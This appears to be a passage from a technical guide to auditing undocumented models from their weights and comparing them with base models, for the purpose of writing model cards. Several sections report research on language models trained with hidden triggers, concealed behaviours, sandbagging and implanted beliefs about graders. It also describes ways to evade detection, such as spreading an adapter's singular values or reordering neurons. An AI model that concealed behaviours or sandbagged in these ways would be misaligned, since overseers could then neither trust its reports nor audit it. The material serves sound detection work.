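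They measured this by assigning each adapter to the class whose k nearest members were closest on average. With k = 1, accuracy on adapters from the 30 held-out classes was 91.3% using ProbeX's encodings and 83.3% using the raw weights. With k = 2, accuracy rose to 93.3% with the encodings but fell to 38.9% with the raw weights. A single very similar adapter may be easy to find from the raw weights, but the encodings group whole classes much more reliably.

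Heo and colleagues ran the same kind of test with MVProbe. On the 1,000-class set with k = 1, MVProbe was right for 94.0% of adapters and ProbeX for 21.2%. With k = 5, accuracy fell to 88.0% for MVProbe and 13.2% for ProbeX. Averaging over more neighbours helps less in this set because each class has only five adapters.

To detect unfamiliar adapters, the program treats one class as normal and measures how far each adapter is from that class's known members. Horwitz and colleagues report the probability that an adapter from the class ranks closer than one from outside it. For ProbeX, this was 0.698 when distance was measured to the nearest member and 0.792 when it was measured to all members. Raw weights gave about 0.5, no better than chance. Heo and colleagues report accuracy instead, so their figures are not directly comparable. Using only the nearest member, they found that ProbeX reached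 81.5% on the 200-class set and 73.2% on the 1,000-class set, while MVProbe reached at least 99.99% on both.

These tests check whether an adapter belongs to one particular ImageNet class. On a public repository, it is harder to tell whether an adapter's subject is unlike anything in the documented collection. A painting style or a private person differs from an ImageNet class in other ways than one dog breed differs from another, so near-perfect scores on these tests don't guarantee that the method would flag such an adapter.

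### Searching for a concept nobody has named

Adapters that generate images of real people are common on model-sharing sites. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that flagged 33,804 of 221,304 models on CivitAI, a site for sharing image generators, as targeting real individuals. An uploader may have good reason to hide whom an adapter depicts, and a moderator can't include someone they don't know of in a list of candidates.

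Their method, SCOPE, searches for a prompt that makes the adapter reveal its main subject. It needs only the adapter and a compatible base model. The search uses the singular value decomposition of the update, which splits the matrix into separate parts:

BA = Σⱼ σⱼ uⱼ vⱼᵀ

Each vⱼ is a direction in the layer's input, uⱼ is the corresponding direction in its output, and the singular value σⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. The adapter changes the layer's output for an input z by an amount whose squared length is

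‖BAz‖² = Σⱼ σⱼ² (vⱼᵀz)²

If the singular values are 10 and 1, the adapter changes the output by 10 for a length-1 input along v₁ and by 1 for one along v₂. It doesn't change the output for an input perpendicular to both. In layers whose inputs represent text, the adapter therefore has a strong effect on words whose vectors point along the directions with the largest singular values.

This test needs no images as long as the layer's input depends only on the prompt. SCOPE therefore uses the text encoder and the key and value matrices of cross-attention. It cannot use the query matrices, even though one of them worked best for ProbeX, because their inputs depend on the unfinished image.

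For each word, SCOPE scales the input vector to length 1, giving ĥ, and multiplies its squared projections on the two strongest directions:

(v₁ᵀĥ)² × (v₂ᵀĥ)²

The product of the two squared projections favours words that match both directions. A word with squared projections of 0.3 and 0.3 scores 0.09, whereas one with 0.6 and 0.05 scores 0.03. Because text encoders often split unusual names into fragments, SCOPE also builds new words from two or three fragments.

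The program then builds three pools of 50 high-scoring words and phrases. One is for the text encoder, and the other two are for the cross-attention layers in the first and second halves of the image network. A full prompt takes three entries from each pool, which allows about 7.5 trillion combinations, ignoring order. SCOPE searches them with an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best of 48 prompts, recombines and alters them, and repeats this for 100 generations. It rescores the words within each complete prompt because their vectors depend on the surrounding text.

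SCOPE generates images only for a shortlist of prompts. It makes five images for each prompt with the adapter and five without it, using the same random seeds. It discards a prompt if the adapter's images vary more among themselves than the base model's do. It ranks the remaining prompts by how closely their images resemble those from the other prompts and, with half the weight, by how much they differ from the base model's images.

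The output is the best prompt and its images, and a person still has to look at them and name the subject. The prompt is usually not a readable sentence. For an adapter for the video-game character Chun-Li, the prompt included several invented words containing "chunli". For a watercolour adapter, the prompt combined "watercolour" with phrases about forests.

### How well the search works

Qiu and colleagues built a benchmark of 164 adapters for two families of image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. They took 48 from public sites and trained the other 116 on pictures of 19 real and 10 invented people. They scored each result by comparing CLIP embeddings of the images SCOPE produced with the average embedding of reference images of the true subject. Their score, called discrepancy, is 1 minus the average cosine similarity, so lower is better.

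On the Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters used for the main comparison, SCOPE's average discrepancy was 0.114. The best of the other methods that received no information about the subject scored 0.383. A method that received example pictures of the subject scored 0.183.

Most of this success comes from reading the weights. When the program used random directions instead of the two strongest, discrepancy rose to 0.334, and with the two weakest it rose to 0.398. Removing the image stage but keeping the search raised it only to 0.130. However, SCOPE selects prompts with the same CLIP model that Qiu and colleagues use to score the results, so the scores may be better than a human judge would give.

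The results depend strongly on the trigger, the word in the training captions that stands for the subject. Qiu and colleagues trained each adapter of a person twice, once with a readable name as the trigger and once with a meaningless string of letters and digits. The table gives the average discrepancies for each kind of subject.

| Subject | SD 1.5, readable trigger | SDXL, readable trigger | SD 1.5, meaningless trigger | SDXL, meaningless trigger |
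|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.078 | 0.111 | 0.224 | 0.204 |
| Invented people | 0.178 | 0.212 | 0.292 | 0.358 |
| Anime characters | 0.123 | 0.173 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Art styles | 0.264 | 0.249 | Not tested | Not tested |

Across both families, a meaningless trigger raised the average discrepancy for people from 0.129 to 0.252. In a separate test, Qiu and colleagues counted a score of 0.3 or less as a match. With a meaningless trigger, the average for invented people on SDXL is too high to count as a match. Real people are probably easier because the base model already connects their names with their faces. An uploader who wanted to hide a subject would probably choose a meaningless trigger, so the last two columns better indicate how well the method would work against concealment.

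Qiu and colleagues also tested a trainer who knows how SCOPE works and tries to spread the update across many directions. They trained new versions of the 29 Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters of people with a penalty on concentrated singular values. Of these, 25 (86.2%) could still produce their subject, and SCOPE failed on one of the 25 (4.0%). SCOPE therefore withstood this attack, but the test used only readable triggers, and a trainer could combine the penalty with an unreadable one.

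SCOPE looks for one main concept, so it may miss a second subject in the same adapter. It searches only short English words and phrases. Qiu and colleagues did not test it on adapters that have been merged or quantized, or on newer image generators that use transformers throughout. They warn that finding no revealing prompt doesn't show that an adapter is harmless.

### Estimating the number of training pictures

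Singular values may also help to estimate how many pictures an adapter was trained on. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama, Kahana and colleagues, 2024) introduced this task. An estimate would be useful in a model description because an adapter trained on five pictures is likely to reproduce them more closely than one trained on 500.

Singular values suit the task because they depend only on the product BA, so they are the same for every choice of R. A program can calculate them without multiplying out the large matrix. The squares of the nonzero singular values are the eigenvalues of

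(BᵀB)(AAᵀ)

which is only 16 × 16 for an adapter of rank 16. In the earlier example, B = (1, 2) and A = (3, 4) give 5 × 25 = 125, so the only singular value is √125, or about 11.2. The rescaled pair, (10, 20) and (0.3, 0.4), gives 500 × 0.25 = 125 again.

The number of pictures plausibly affects these values. A few similar pictures may change the weights in only a few directions, while a larger and more varied set may change them in more. But the learning rate and the number of steps also affect the values, so an estimate of the number of pictures based on adapters trained with one group of settings could be wrong for an adapter trained with different settings.

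The attack on SCOPE shows how much singular values can change when the pictures stay the same. Qiu and colleagues measured how concentrated they were with

Σⱼ σⱼ⁴ / (Σⱼ σⱼ²)²

This measure equals 1 if the update has a single direction and 1/n if it has n equally strong ones. The penalty lowered the average from 0.127 to 0.013, equivalent to going from about 8 equally strong directions to about 77. The attacked adapters had the same training pictures, captions and number of steps as the originals, so a program that estimated the number of pictures from the spread of singular values could produce very different estimates for the two versions.

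## Asking what a fine-tuned language model has learned

A fine-tuned language model is harder to describe than a classifier or an image-generation adapter because it has no list of classes and can produce any text. Fine-tuning can change its tone, the facts it gives and whether it refuses requests, all at once, and some changes appear only on rare prompts. For example, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made a version of Qwen3-8B that mentions basketball in its answers when the message starts with "Your SEP code is 432". With any other code, or none, it answers like an ordinary assistant, so a user who didn't know about SEP codes would have no reason to test for this behavior.

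Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT) trains a LoRA adapter that, when added to a fine-tuned model, makes the model answer a question about how it differs from its base model.

### Training the adapter

The training examples are fine-tuned models whose changes are known. Goel and colleagues start with a question and its answer, such as "What topic were you trained on?" and "Harry Potter". They tell another language model to answer ordinary questions as a Harry Potter fan would, then fine-tune a copy of the base model M on those answers. They repeat this with other topics to produce a collection of fine-tuned models Mᵢ, each with a question qᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ.

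They then train a single adapter A on the whole collection. At each step, the program adds A to one of the fine-tuned models, asks the question and adjusts A to make the correct answer more probable. The training loss is

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log P(yᵢₜ | qᵢ, yᵢ,<ₜ; Mᵢ ⊕ A)

Here n is the number of fine-tuned models, yᵢₜ is the t-th token of the correct answer, yᵢ,<ₜ are the tokens before it, and Mᵢ ⊕ A is the fine-tuned model with the adapter added. A correct answer that is a single token contributes 4.6 to the sum if its probability is 0.01 and 0.1 if its probability is 0.9. Training changes A but not the fine-tuned models.

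In each layer, the combined model's weights are the sum of the base weights, the fine-tuning change, and the product of the LoRA adapter's two matrices. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, so it doesn't matter which of those pairs the file contains.

DIT runs the model, so it isn't strictly a weight-reading method. A DIT adapter works only on models fine-tuned from the base model it was trained for, so the user first has to identify the base using weight distances or lineage tests.

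### Hidden topics

The first experiment used 4,760 fine-tuned versions of each base model, each with its own hidden topic and a three-digit code that triggers it. To keep the topics hidden, Goel and colleagues penalised any departure from the base model's answers when the code was wrong or missing. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of the models and tested it on the other 100, whose topics were not in the training set.

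They compared DIT with asking the model directly and with asking it 20 ordinary questions. In both cases, OpenAI's o4-mini guessed the topic from the answers. They also repeated the 20 questions with the correct code, to show how well someone could do if they already knew the trigger. Another run of o4-mini scored each guess from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical). For example, it gave "Artistic Expression" a 4 when the topic was "Art Exhibitions". The table shows the average scores.

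| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-1B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 1.17 | 1.21 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| 20 questions | 2.12 | 1.38 | 1.82 | 1.46 | 1.55 |
| 20 questions with the code | 4.66 | 4.73 | 4.72 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
| DIT, without the code | 4.29 | 4.76 | 4.71 | 4.14 | 4.82 |

On the three larger models, DIT did about as well without the code as 20 questions did with it. Goel and colleagues also tried a more active search, in which GPT-5.1 could send up to 20 messages to both the base and the fine-tuned model. This did worse than the fixed 20 questions, and raising the limit to 100 messages on Qwen3-4B barely helped.

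The DIT adapter also worked on a kind of trigger that was not in its training. When the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, the adapter still scored at least 4.58 on Qwen3-4B. When fine-tuning had changed all the weights instead of adding a small adapter, the score was 4.58 on Gemma3-4B but only 2.75 on Qwen3-4B. The weakness was in DIT, because asking the Qwen models 20 questions with the code scored 4.53, which showed that they had learned their topics.

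Training the adapter takes many labelled models, but not necessarily thousands. On Qwen3-4B, the score was 3.78 with 145 fine-tuned models, 4.49 with 582 and 4.78 with all 4,660. Each fine-tuned model took about 29 seconds to train on a rented GPU and cost 1.6 cents, so the full collection cost about $75, not counting the text. One adapter can then be used on every suitable model derived from that base.

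### News stories

The second experiment tested whether DIT could summarise what a model had learned in a sentence. Goel and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 8,860 headlines and then 100 stories for each, telling it to spread the headline's content over many sentences. They fine-tuned one model on each set of stories. They trained the adapter on 8,760 of these models, then had it try to produce the headline for each of the other 100.

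DIT scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B, while asking the models 20 questions about their training data scored 1.98 and 2.25. The strongest alternative, having the model write a news story and then summarise it, scored 3.65 and 4.11. However, it used the exact prompt from the fine-tuning data, which someone examining a model with an empty model card wouldn't know.

Some of the wrong summaries sounded just as plausible as the right ones. For a model trained on stories about removing armed officers from schools, DIT described stories about removing school uniforms. For another, trained on stories about officials moving money from libraries to road repairs, DIT gave the topic as delays to the road repairs. That answer still scored 3 out of 5, although anyone who copied it into a model card would record the opposite of what happened.

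### What DIT cannot report

The adapters failed almost completely on kinds of change they were not trained on. On Qwen3-4B, the adapter trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on the news models, and the adapter trained on news scored 1.22 on the hidden topics. Gemma3-4B gave similar results. Asking the model directly, with no adapter, scored about the same. Goel and colleagues blame the limited variety of their training examples and expect a larger, more varied collection to help.

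DIT also failed to find triggers. Goel and colleagues trained a new adapter to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, and it gave the correct code for none of the 100 test models for any of the five base models. They suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder than reporting the topic. A program can check whether a password is correct without containing it in readable form, and a fine-tuned model may similarly recognise a code without being able to produce it. To report the topic, the model only has to start behaving somewhat as it would after the trigger. They call this explanation partly speculative.

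The adapter might also interfere with the change it is meant to describe, and it can't directly compare the model with its base, because only the combined model runs.

### A wider range of behaviours

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended DIT to a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a wider range of changes. They trained their main adapter on about 600 fine-tuned models in six categories, including odd habits, triggered behaviours and harmful roles. They added a second stage of training, direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a worse one. The preferred answers were accurate descriptions, and the worse ones were inaccurate or described unrelated behaviours.

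Their main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have a concealed behaviour, such as flattery or covert political loyalty, and not to admit it when asked. An automated investigator could chat with each model and use one other tool before giving ten guesses. It named the behaviour correctly in 59% of runs with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that examined a model's internal values.

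This is stronger evidence than the DIT results because the adapter had not trained on models like these. But a run counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right, and someone writing a model card would still have to decide which guess to believe.

The adapter also helped with nine models trained to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. A program condensed its answers into five guesses, and at least one guess was right in 57.8% of runs. The answers described the missing refusals but never the cipher, so the adapter, like DIT, could reveal a behaviour without revealing its trigger.

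Larger models gave better descriptions. In tests on Qwen3 models, the share of correct answers about new behaviours from familiar categories rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% with 14 billion. The adapter was worse at reporting behaviours already in its base model. For two concealed behaviours, the share of correct answers was 22% and 26% when the behaviour came from later fine-tuning, but 8% and 10% when it was in the base model throughout the adapter's training. A description produced this way may therefore leave out much of what a model inherited from its base.

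### Comparing a model with its base

Other methods need no labelled collection because they compare the fine-tuned model's responses with those of its base. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores, called logits, that the two models give to each possible next token. For a token v after the text x, the difference is

Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ_FT(x) − ℓᵛ_B(x)

where ℓ_FT is the fine-tuned model's score and ℓ_B is the base model's.

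With the recommended settings, the program runs both models on the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 passages of ordinary web text. At every position, it records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. It then returns the 100 tokens that appear most often in these lists.

This can reveal changes that are invisible in the model's normal output. Suppose fine-tuning on cake recipes raises the score of "cake" from 12 points below the leading token's to 9 points below. "Cake" becomes about 20 times as likely relative to the leading token, but still only 0.012% as likely as that token, so a user would almost never see it. The program would detect the rise if it happened at many positions.

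A variant uses matrix factorisation, as collaborative probing does, but without negative numbers, to sort the tokens into groups that tend to rise together. Kocher and colleagues tried it on a model trained on false facts about cake baking and code comments. One group was about baking, another was mostly about code, and a third contained almost only fragments of words in capitals. The third group came from the headings of the training documents, so it reflects the formatting of those documents rather than what the model learned about the world.

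*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduced an earlier method, the Activation Difference Lens, which compares activations, the values that a model computes in its hidden layers. According to Kocher and colleagues, the method averages the difference between the two models' activations over ordinary text, finds tokens that fit this average, and pushes the model's activations further in the same direction to make the learned behaviour appear in the text it generates.

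The paper introducing that method warns that models fine-tuned on one narrow subject are unrealistically easy to detect. Mixing ordinary text into the training data makes the subject harder to find. Kocher and colleagues tested mixtures with up to twice as much ordinary text as subject text. At every ratio, their method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens did, and it helped a GPT-5 investigator more.

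Researchers have tried both Diff Mining and introspection adapters on a difficult case, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 implanted false beliefs about what automatic graders reward. Its developers also trained it to conceal these beliefs. Across 100 questions, Shenoy and colleagues' adapter brought out 16 of the beliefs, compared with 2 without the adapter. Diff Mining found tokens related to about a third of the 52.

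A token is less informative than a statement, so the two results aren't equivalent. Diff Mining listed "chocolate", but the implanted belief was that graders prefer recipes with chocolate even where it doesn't belong. Kocher and colleagues could match the tokens to the beliefs because they had the full list of beliefs. Someone without it would have to guess what "chocolate" meant and then test the guess. The adapter produced statements, but none of them included the overall aim of pleasing the graders.

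The choice of text also affects what Diff Mining finds. It found colour words linked to a belief about answers in Spanish when run on Spanish or multilingual text, and a set of mathematics problems revealed a belief about writing probabilities as odds. An unusual language or subject may therefore need its own run.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about activations. Its training data contained no activations from fine-tuned models, so this method doesn't need a labelled collection of such models either. Shenoy and colleagues' AuditBench comparison included activation oracles among the tools that examined internal values, the best of which reached 44%.

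### Predicting training data without generating text

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates what share of a model's fine-tuning data came from each of several known categories. The user needs the base weights, the fine-tuned weights and sample texts from every category.

Fine-tuning moves the weights from θ_base to θ_ref, but uploaders rarely publish the steps in between. WARP replaces them with points along a path between the two. In the simplest version, these are

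θₜ = (1 − αₜ)θ_base + αₜθ_ref

with 15 values of αₜ between 0 and 1. At each point, the program calculates how training on a sample text would change the weights, and how far that change points towards the finished model:

mₜ = ⟨−gₜ, θ_ref − θₜ⟩ / ‖θ_ref − θₜ‖

Here gₜ is the gradient of the loss for that text. Suppose there are only two weights and the finished model lies in the direction (1, 0). A text that would move the weights by (3, 4) scores 3, and one that would move them by (0, 5) scores 0. Texts from categories that made up much of the training data should score higher. A small network then converts the average scores for each category into estimated shares of the training data.

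Huang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2-small and BERT-base, which encodes text but isn't designed to write it. The categories came from four standard text collections and included news topics and review ratings. For each collection, they fine-tuned 40 copies of each model on 5,000 texts, with the categories mixed in known proportions. In each round, they trained the small network on 32 copies and tested it on the other 8.

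One baseline assigns every category an equal share. The other, a loss test, counts the sample texts in each category that the fine-tuned model predicts better than its base model does. The table gives the average error per category in percentage points. For each model, it uses the version of WARP with the lowest overall error.

| Text collection | Equal shares | BERT, loss test | BERT, WARP | GPT-2, loss test | GPT-2, WARP |
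|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (3 classes) | 22.0 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 21.4 | 10.6 |
| AG News (4 classes) | 17.9 | 8.4 | 3.4 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Yelp (5 classes) | 14.9 | 6.4 | 2.3 | 9.1 | 12.9 |
| Yahoo (10 classes) | 6.9 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Average | 15.4 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 14.1 | 10.4 |

WARP had a lower average error than the loss test on both models, but the loss test did better on two of the four collections for each model. A simpler version of WARP, which needs no labelled fine-tuned models, had an average error of 8.6 points on BERT and 12.7 on GPT-2. It therefore beat the loss test only on GPT-2, although the paper's text claims that it beat every baseline.

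WARP generates no text, but it passes text through the model, so it isn't strictly weight reading either. It can divide the training data only among categories the user has thought of. Huang and colleagues leave open whether it would work on modern language models, which often go through several stages of training on dozens of kinds of data.

*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) predicts, directly from a model's weights, which of them fine-tuning changed. Its best version scored 5 points higher than the next-best method on macro-F1, a measure that counts changed and unchanged weights equally. Subtracting the base model's weights would give the exact answer, so the prediction is useful mainly when the base model is unavailable. It also shows only where the model changed, not what it learned.

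*Extracting information from fine-tuned weights*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, reports that the weights of fine-tuned language models contain information about their training data, and that a partly fine-tuned model can sometimes be used to predict the final weights. The abstract doesn't name the models or labels, or give a baseline or accuracy, so it is little help in choosing a method.

Language models can't yet replace these specialised methods by reading weights as text. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion weights to work out a one-layer transformer's output from the transformer's weights. The language model could extract information from those weights but couldn't perform, in one pass, the several operations needed to combine it.

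### What each method requires

All five methods in this table depend on knowing the base model. A comparison with the wrong base would mix the effects of fine-tuning with the differences between two unrelated models.

| Method | Labelled fine-tuned models | Text to run | Internal values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIT | Hundreds or thousands | One question | None | A phrase or sentence |
| Introspection adapter | About 600 | A set of general questions | None | Several possible descriptions |
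| Diff Mining | None | Ordinary text | None | A list of tokens |
| Activation Difference Lens | None | Ordinary text | Activations | Tokens and altered text |
| WARP | 32, or none for the simpler version | Samples from each category | Gradients | Shares of known categories |

DIT and introspection adapters need the base weights for training and the fine-tuned weights for use. Diff Mining needs only token scores from the base and fine-tuned models, but both must divide text into the same tokens. Diff Mining is a sensible first step for a single model, and Kocher and colleagues recommend using it early in any audit. Training an adapter makes more sense when many undocumented models share a base.

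### Telling a true description from an invention

A fluent answer is weak evidence about the model, because an adapter trained to name a behaviour will usually name one whether or not the model has it. Shenoy and colleagues found that their adapter often attributed behaviours from its training examples to models that didn't have them, especially to the unmodified base model. Its answers also depended on the mix of training examples. Adding harmless roles lowered the share of correct answers about one group of AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%.

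One necessary control is therefore to ask the same questions of models without the behaviour. All 100 test models in each DIT experiment had something for the adapter to describe, so the scores don't show what it would output for a model that didn't. The controls should include the base model and some models fine-tuned on harmless data, since an adapter might respond to any change in the weights.

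Shenoy and colleagues' results on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on certain tasks, show why this matters. Their adapter claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers from two models that did it and in 15.8% of answers from comparable models that didn't. Suppose 5% of the models a user examines are sandbagging. The probability that a single such claim comes from one of them is

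(0.05 × 0.33) / (0.05 × 0.33 + 0.95 × 0.158) ≈ 0.10

Such claims are useful as a reason to investigate, but about nine in ten would be false. The details were also unreliable, because many answers described a password and a subject like those in the adapter's training examples instead of the model's actual behaviour.

Test models should also include kinds of change that were absent from the adapter's training, because new examples of familiar kinds are much easier. When Shenoy and colleagues increased the number of training categories for a 14-billion-weight Qwen model from one to seven, the share of correct answers on new behaviours from familiar categories rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the share rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. Nobody knows whether an undocumented model's change is of a familiar kind, so the lower AuditBench figures are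 the safer guide.

Matched pairs of models can rule out other shortcuts. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) gives Claude the weights of two copies of a small Gemma model. Both copies were fine-tuned in the same way on the same questions, but only one learned to give the correct answers. The prompt doesn't identify the copies. Claude may do calculations on the weights but may not run either model. The copies share a base model and a training procedure, so recognising either of these can't help Claude tell them apart. Without such a control, a language model may answer from memory, as Claude did when naming classes in Ahmed's experiment.

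The most direct check is to test the behaviour. To check a description that a model recommends chocolate in unsuitable recipes, the user can ask both the model and its base for recipes and count how often chocolate appears. Whoever counts shouldn't know which model produced which recipe. A clear difference supports the description, regardless of how the user obtained it.

Finding no difference is harder to interpret, because the behaviour may need a trigger that the description doesn't mention. DIT could correctly report "basketball" for the model with the SEP code, yet ordinary questions wouldn't get the model to mention basketball. Logit Diff Amplification, which Kocher and colleagues describe, can help by exaggerating the difference between the two models' token scores while generating text, which makes rare behaviours more common. If the exaggeration is too weak, the behaviour may stay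 hidden, and if it is too strong, the text stops making sense.

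## Checking an inferred description and recording it

A wrong prediction based on a model's weights can look as convincing as a right one. Before adding a prediction to a model card, the user needs to know how often such predictions are right, which depends on the method and on how common the predicted property is.

### Rare concepts

Suppose a repository has 10,000 image classifiers and 1% of them recognise peacocks. A metanetwork gives the right answer for 90% of the models that recognise peacocks and for 90% of those that don't. Someone who uses it to search for peacock classifiers gets these results:

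| | Returned | Not returned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise peacocks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Do not recognise peacocks | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 returned models, or 8.3%, recognise peacocks. The share of returned models that are correct is the search's precision. If a share p of all models has the concept, and the metanetwork returns a share s of those models and a share f of the others, then

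precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

In Model Jungle's classifier tests, each model was trained on half of the 100 classes, so p, the share of models trained on a given class, is 0.5. The same metanetwork would have 90% precision in those tests. The best accuracy on those classifiers is 97.3%, but if the false positive and false negative rates were both 2.7%, precision would be only about 27% at p = 0.01. To find 90% of the peacock models with 90% precision at that p, the false positive rate f would have to be about 0.1%.

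Accuracy is a poor measure for rare concepts. A program that never returned a model would be right about 99% of these models, compared with 90% for the metanetwork. The metanetwork's negative answers are more reliable than its positive ones, since only 10 of the 8,920 models it did not return recognise peacocks.

Confidence scores need a similar correction. If half of the training models had a class, a well-calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a model has it. When only 1% of models have the class, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 9 to 99, again a probability of 8.3%. This correction assumes that public peacock classifiers resemble those used in training.

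Kahana and colleagues' ProbeLog searches are closer to this situation than Model Jungle is, because each class makes up only about 0.1% of the outputs in their collection of ImageNet classifiers.

Checking the returned models with a second method raises precision. If the second method is also right 90% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the first method's, it keeps 81 correct models and 99 wrong ones, for a precision of 45%. A third such check would raise this to 88%. Two metanetworks that read the same matrix would probably share many errors, so running the models is a better second check.

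### A checking procedure

The user should test a method on documented models that played no part in building it, and compare it with simple baselines, such as copying the labels of the nearest documented relative or predicting from summary statistics of each layer's weights. Shin and colleagues found that these statistics predicted training classes with 65.8% accuracy on Model Jungle's ResNet tree, where guessing scores 50%, so a method that scores 65% there does no better than the statistics. For image-generation adapters, Horwitz and colleagues reached 14.7% with such statistics when choosing among 30 held-out classes, compared with 3.3% by guessing.

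A random split into training and test models can make the test too easy, because near-copies of a test model may end up in the training set. A stricter test holds out whole classes. For example, the user can remove every peacock model from the training set, then check whether the method can name the class when given those models. A metanetwork with a fixed list of classes can't name a class it wasn't trained on, but the user can see what it outputs instead and how confident it is.

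Holding out whole trees shows whether a metanetwork's confidence drops, as it should, when a model's ancestor is unfamiliar.

To calibrate a method, the user groups its test predictions by confidence and calculates the share in each group that were right. If 200 predictions had a confidence of about 0.9 and 150 of them were right, the user records a future confidence of 0.9 as 0.75, then adjusts it for how common the class is.

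A small test set can't show that false detections are very rare. If a method makes no false detections on n models that lack a class, its true false detection rate, f, could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. Model Jungle has 200 test models per tree, and about 100 of them lack any given class. Making no false detections on those 100 therefore shows only that f is below about 3% for that class. To show that f is below 0.1%, the user would need to test about 3,000 models without the class and get no false detections.

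The method should also be able to return "unknown". If a model is further from the centre of the nearest tree than any known member, the user should discard all its class predictions. For other models, the user should list a class only if its corrected confidence is above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold usually gives more accurate answers but fewer of them, so the user should report both the accuracy and the share of models that received an answer.

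The last step is to run the model to confirm the most important claims. Horwitz and colleagues use a model's training classes as a proxy for the concepts it can recognise, but training on a class doesn't guarantee that the model recognises it well. The training data may have included only a few peacocks, for example, or the trainer may have stopped too early.

To test output 31 of the fifty-output classifier, the user could collect 100 photographs of peacocks and 100 of similar birds. If output 31 has the highest score for 88 of the peacocks, the true rate for photographs of this kind is probably between 80% and 93%. The similar birds are needed because an output that responds to any large bird would also score highly on the peacocks.

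Reading weights first reduces the number of models to run. In the search of 10,000 classifiers, the user would need complete files for only the 1,080 returned models. If all the models were the size of ViT-Base, the user would download about 370 gigabytes instead of 3.4 terabytes.

### How well the benchmarks represent real repositories

Horwitz and colleagues built Model Jungle to simulate a public repository, but its models are much more uniform than public ones. Every classifier has 50 classes from CIFAR100. The tests therefore don't show how well the methods would work on a model with three classes or 1,000, or on classes that overlap, such as "bird" and "peacock". A metanetwork may also have learned to detect the effects of training on CIFAR100's small tiger pictures rather than on tiger pictures in general. Fine-tuning models from the same tree on tigers from another dataset would test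 this.

The trees in Model Jungle are also unusually easy to separate, because different teams trained the classifiers' roots and each classifier is one step from its root. Public trees can include long chains of descendants, merged models and quantized copies, which are harder to sort. Shin and colleagues found that even a few models in the wrong tree reduced accuracy.

Shin and colleagues ran all their experiments on Model Jungle, so their evidence for subtracting a reference covers only vision models of moderate size. They expect the method to be most valuable for large language models, which have much larger matrices and many fine-tuned descendants, but they leave this to future work.

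ProbeLog's results give a rough idea of how much accuracy might fall on public models. Its accuracy was 72.8% on Kahana and colleagues' own classifiers but 40.6% on classifiers that Hugging Face users uploaded, though differences in how people define and name classes may explain some of the drop. ProbeLog runs models, so the drop could be larger or smaller for methods that read weights.

Training and testing on public models would be more realistic, but the labels would have to come from existing model cards, which most models lack. Kahana and colleagues couldn't determine how many of the non-empty cards had useful information about training data.

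Labels taken from model cards can also be wrong. Chae and colleagues cite research that found a gap between the performance providers claimed and how their models performed in independent use. They acknowledge that developers have incentives to describe their models favourably.

Wrong labels do the most damage when a class is rare. If 1% of models recognise peacocks and 1% of the cards for other models list peacocks by mistake, about half of the models labelled "peacock" have the wrong label. Running every training model to check its labels may take too long, but the user should at least run the models in the test set to check theirs.

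### Models altered to mislead

A publisher can change a model's weights without changing its function, for example by reordering its neurons. If the neurons in a layer have incoming weight vectors of similar size that are roughly perpendicular to one another, moving every neuron to a new position changes the weight matrix by about √2 times its own size, far more than fine-tuning normally does. The model would then appear to belong to no known tree, and a metanetwork applied to it could give meaningless predictions.

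The distance rule for "unknown" should catch a change this large. If the user has a candidate root, matching each neuron to the most similar one in the root may also restore the order. Matching would not undo some other disguises, such as changes to an attention layer's query and key matrices that leave their product the same. Running the model avoids the problem.

### Recording the findings

A model card should show how the user arrived at each entry, using one of four labels:

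- Declared: the uploader stated it.
- Inherited: it comes from the documentation of an identified ancestor.
- Inferred: a method predicted it from the weights or from the model's responses.
- Tested: somebody ran the model on examples with known answers.

Each entry also needs a method, a confidence level and a date. The card should include a checksum of the weights file (a short code computed from its contents), because an uploader can replace the file later.

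Here is a short card for the fifty-output classifier. All the findings are invented.

| Field | Entry | Status | Method | Confidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | ViT-Base, 50 outputs | Declared | Configuration file, which agrees with the weight shapes | High | 1 Oct 2026 |
| Ancestor | Google's supervised ViT-Base | Inferred | Weight distance, within the range of known descendants | 0.98 | 1 Oct 2026 |
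| Ancestor's training data | ImageNet | Inherited | Ancestor's model card | 0.93 | 1 Oct 2026 |
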